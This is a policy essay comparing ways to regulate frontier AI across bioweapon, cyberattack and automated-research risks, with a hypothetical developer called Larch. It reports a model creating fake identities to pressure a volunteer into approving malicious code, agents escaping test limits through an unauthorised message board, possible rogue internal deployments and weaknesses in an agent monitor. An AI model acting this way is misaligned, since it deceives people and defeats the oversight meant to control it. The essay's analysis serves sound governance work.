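How much a model helps is uncertain. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet but not AI. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants the methods or told them which materials to choose.

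Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. The researchers pooled the results afterwards and estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. For the core sequence, the estimate was about 1.3. If that is right, 87 of 1,000 similar novices would succeed with AI, compared with 66 without it.

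Those models are now more than a year old, and developers have since become more cautious. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds, which concerns known kinds of weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

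A release-level restriction fits this danger well as long as the model stays on its developer's servers. Officials can test the finished model, let medical researchers use it and keep it from everyone else. But a realistic test takes time. The novice trial lasted longer than a 45-day provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, and its results came out six months after it ended. Officials would have to renew the order or rely on quicker tests, which may mislead. The models in the trial had scored well on written biology tests but often gave participants wrong genetic sequences.

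A training-level rule could act earlier by keeping dangerous biological data out of the model. In March, however, officials would have to guess how useful the finished model would be in a laboratory, which was hard to judge even for existing models. An organisation-level rule would make Larch guard its weights and maintain its filters, but it would not cover a small laboratory that trained a specialised model on well-chosen data.

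### Cyberattacks

Anthropic's Mythos, the model at the centre of June's export-control dispute, has "dramatic cyber hacking capabilities", according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that an early version of Mythos, working with one researcher, found an attack that halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that experts had already examined for two years. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of AI use. The discovery made people safer because nobody had deployed HAWK and its designers withdrew it the next day, but a criminal who found a similar flaw in software already in use would have kept it secret.

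AI agents can also cause harm that no user asked for. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that Mythos 5 created fake identities during a British government test. It used them to press a real volunteer on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to approve malicious code. The testers found no evidence of harm outside the test. The Hugging Face attack did reach outside computers. The House of Commons committee letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents got past the limits of their test by communicating through an unauthorised message board.

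A rule that applied only at release would have prevented neither incident. An organisation-level rule is the better instrument for accidents during development, because it could require developers to isolate their test computers, watch what agents do and report escapes.

Release-level restriction is more useful against criminals, because it can give defenders a head start. Anthropic restricted Mythos voluntarily, at first letting selected organisations use it to find and repair flaws. Developers can also refuse outside testing, though a law could make it compulsory. In September, Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) records a minister's later assurance, on 3 December, that Britain's AI Security Institute still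 tests the most capable models before deployment.

### What happened when Moonshot removed attack material

A government could instead restrict what a model learns. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this voluntarily with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026. Moonshot measured how well the model could write working attack code and reduced that ability before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Removing attack material from the training data cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

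The removal roughly doubled the number of the test's tasks that the model fails. But the previous Kimi model scored only 33%. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points, and the removal cancelled about a sixth of that gain. A likely reason for the gain is that Moonshot also gave the new model much more reinforcement learning, including in programming. A model that becomes good at writing and repairing software probably also becomes better at breaking it. To prevent that, legislators would have to restrict training in programming, which is among the most useful things these models do.

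The removal may also not last, because anyone who downloads the weights could retrain the model on attack material. A content rule therefore works better for a model that stays on its developer's servers, where the developer controls later training.

Maier notes that K3.1 Pro uses the same pretrained base as its predecessor. A rule that applied only to new pretraining runs would therefore have missed the rise from 33% to 81%, which a test of the finished model would have detected.

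Content rules may suit biology better than hacking. Laboratory data on dangerous viruses is more specialised than ordinary programming data, so a developer could leave it out of training while weakening other abilities less. The Kimi result cannot settle this, because it concerns only one company and one skill.

### AI research with little human oversight

AI research can go wrong even if nobody misuses or releases a model. A developer might let its model choose experiments, write training code and judge the results until its staff no longer understood how the next model was built. If that next model had goals its developer did not intend, it might already have access to the company's computers.

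In September, Anthropic proposed three measurements to help outsiders follow this process: how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

A law could use such a figure as a trigger, for example by requiring stricter oversight once AI leads half of a developer's research. But the developer would then have a reason to understate AI's role. Suppose Larch's model proposes 50 experiments, an engineer approves the list in ten minutes, and the model runs them. Larch could say that the engineer led the project. Outside evaluators would have to examine how the work was done, and they might reasonably disagree about who led it.

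### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny adds that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

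METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to stop the pace from rising further over the next year. But AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model without human help.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of handling the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less closely tuned to such tests than its rivals' models are. Success on well-defined tasks may also not carry over to messier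 work.

Internal models made the acceleration easier to see. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the most recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump with Mythos. A regulator that examined only released models would also have difficulty seeing the acceleration.

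### The evidence the public could not see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included estimates of progress in training methods, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

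A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair replied the same day that protecting secrets from competitors was no reason to withhold them from a committee that would keep them confidential, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

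Publishing better training methods would help others build dangerous models sooner, but METR's reviews suggest that a company's own summary is not enough. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the company's published evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

Anthropic's next report raised a similar problem. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below a twofold speedup, and it called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but judged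 it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a law had imposed duties at that threshold, whether they applied to Anthropic could have depended on evidence that only Anthropic and the evaluator it chose had seen.

### Which restriction reaches research inside a company?

Some of the risk comes from how companies supervise the agents they already use. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents and found weaknesses in it. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems,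 but METR had not verified this.

An organisation-level restriction best suits the danger of losing control of AI. It can require a developer to record what its agents do, keep people in charge of important decisions and let evaluators examine unreleased models. It could also give a regulator a legal right to confidential evidence, so that a company could not cancel an awkward check halfway through. METR already works at the organisation level, and in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) it planned to assess the risk of losing control for each company "as an entity" rather than for a single model.

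But openness alone would not slow the research. If evaluators found that Larch's staff no longer understood their model's research, someone would need the power to stop that research. Amodei's proposed "speed limit" on self-improving AI would restrict research, so it is a training-level obligation, even if a fact about the company triggers it and inspectors inside the company enforce it.

A cap on individual training runs is a poor substitute for restricting the developer. It might delay Larch's next model, but Larch could keep using the current one to search for better training methods. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a related difficulty, in which a model above the compute threshold discovers a new design and the developer uses it to train a powerful model below the threshold. Legislators could extend the rule to any model that a covered model had helped to create, but they would then have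 to decide how much help counts and whether the rule should also cover the new model's successors.

A release-level restriction would come too late unless it also covered internal deployment. If it did, Larch might have to pass a test before its engineers used the model in August. That would help, but the test could not show how much the staff would rely on the model by December.

### How long does each restriction last?

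Restricting one company's model helps less once similar models are available elsewhere. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are some months behind the leading American ones, though the gap can be small for particular skills. Moonshot reported in a launch post on its Kimi site that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a demanding programming test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%.

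Suppose open-weight developers match Larch's model six months after its planned October release. Blocking the release would then give the government until April at most, unless the other developers or their governments also hold back. Six months is a useful head start against hacking, because software companies can fix the flaws that defenders find. It is less useful against biological weapons, because the human body can't be patched like software and governments may need years to prepare vaccines and other defences.

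Using the models is also becoming cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $100,000 search that found the flaw in HAWK would cost about $7,700 after one year and $590 after two. Benchmarks are easier to repeat than research, so the cost of research may fall more slowly. But if only governments and large gangs can afford to use an ability now, others may soon be able to afford it too.

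As more dangerous models come from companies below the threshold, organisation-level rules cover a smaller share of them, though they still cover the biggest developers. Release-level rules still work against models that run on companies' servers, although officials have more sellers to watch. These rules can't restrict weights that are already public.

Only training-level rules could stop a capability from spreading in the first place. They would work only if every capable developer obeyed them and legislators kept tightening the limits as training methods improved.

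Automated AI research probably spreads more slowly than hacking, because exploiting it takes a lot of computing power. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users. A small group with the same model could run far fewer experiments. That favours a rule based on a developer's spending, at least for now. But Barnett warns that a model able to automate research might find better methods mostly by thinking, without much training. If so, spending would become a poorer guide to the danger.

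### The instruments compared

The table assumes that the organisation-level rule covers Larch from January and that the release-level rule does not cover internal deployment.

| | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research with little human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the danger arises** | Mainly once the public has access, or after a theft | During testing, and more widely after release | Once staff use the model for research |
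| **Who could cause it** | A determined user or a thief | Users, thieves or the AI agents themselves | The developer or its agents |
| **Organisation-level, from January** | Protects weights and maintains filters; misses small specialised laboratories | Secures tests and monitors agents; misses small and foreign developers | Best fit, if evaluators can see the evidence and someone can act on it |
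| **Training-level, before or during the March run** | Can keep out dangerous data; officials must guess what the model will be able to do | Removing attack material helped only a little at Moonshot | Can delay a successor; a cap on runs misses research with existing models |
| **Release-level, in October** | Best fit for a model on its developer's servers; misses theft and foreign open-weight models | Gives defenders a head start; misses accidents during testing | Too late |
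| **What spread does** | Any public copy could be enough | More attackers can afford to use it | Matters less while research needs many chips |

No instrument is the best fit for all three dangerous capabilities. A government worried about only one of them could reasonably choose a single instrument, but the same model may have all three.

### What a combination could add

The simplest combination uses a compute threshold to determine which developers are covered, then applies obligations to the whole organisation. The state laws already do this in a mild form. Suppose a law covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations or spends over $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. Larch meets both conditions. The spending test would also cover a rival that found a way to train powerful models with very little compute.

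Under this law, Larch must secure its weights, monitor its agents and give evaluators access before the March run. The evaluators test the model in July, before the engineers start using it. If they find that it can attack hospitals unaided, Larch has to keep it on isolated computers. Officials then have until October to decide whether defenders should get the model first.

The main advantage of combining instruments is that an organisation-level duty can supply evidence for a better release-level decision. In June, evaluators already inside Anthropic could have told officials how serious the reported weakness in its models' safeguards was, and the company might have repaired it without shutting anything down.

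Legislators could also match the obligations to the developer's size. A small laboratory whose only large model took just over 10^25 operations to train would have to test it for dangerous capabilities but not pay for permanent evaluators. This is compatible with Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating companies, which still allows some requirements for particular models within a wider set of duties.

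### Why more restrictions may be worse

Each extra required approval is another chance to stop a safe model by mistake. Suppose again that ten of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a check stops 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Now suppose that officials must approve the developer, the training run and the release before a model reaches the public, and that errors in the three checks are independent.

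| | One check | Three checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous models released** | 2 | 0.08 on average |
| **Safe models blocked** | 99 | 268 |
| **Total cost if a catastrophe costs $500 billion** | $1,198 billion | $577 billion |
| **Total cost if it costs $10 billion** | $218 billion | $537 billion |

As before, wrongly blocking a safe model costs $2 billion, so the extra checks are worthwhile only if a catastrophe would cost more than about $176 billion. They may make sense for an engineered pandemic but not for most cyberattacks. If the three agencies relied on the same evaluators, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the extra checks would catch fewer dangerous models than the table shows.

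The more serious objection is that requiring several permissions gives officials more power over a developer, because they can stop it by winning a dispute over any one of them. Anthropic's year gives some idea of this power. While the company was fighting the Pentagon's designation in court, a different department took two of its models offline. A combined law would give such powers a firmer legal basis, and a government that disliked a company could use them one after another.

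Supporters can answer that a combination need not include three permissions. Congress could require security, testing and access for evaluators at every stage, but create only one power to stop a model and require a judge to quickly review any use of it. This would answer most of the objection about errors, because a failed inspection would not block anything by itself. It would do less to answer the objection about power, because evaluators who spent years inside Larch would collect many reports of small failures, and an official looking for a reason to stop its next model would probably find one among them.
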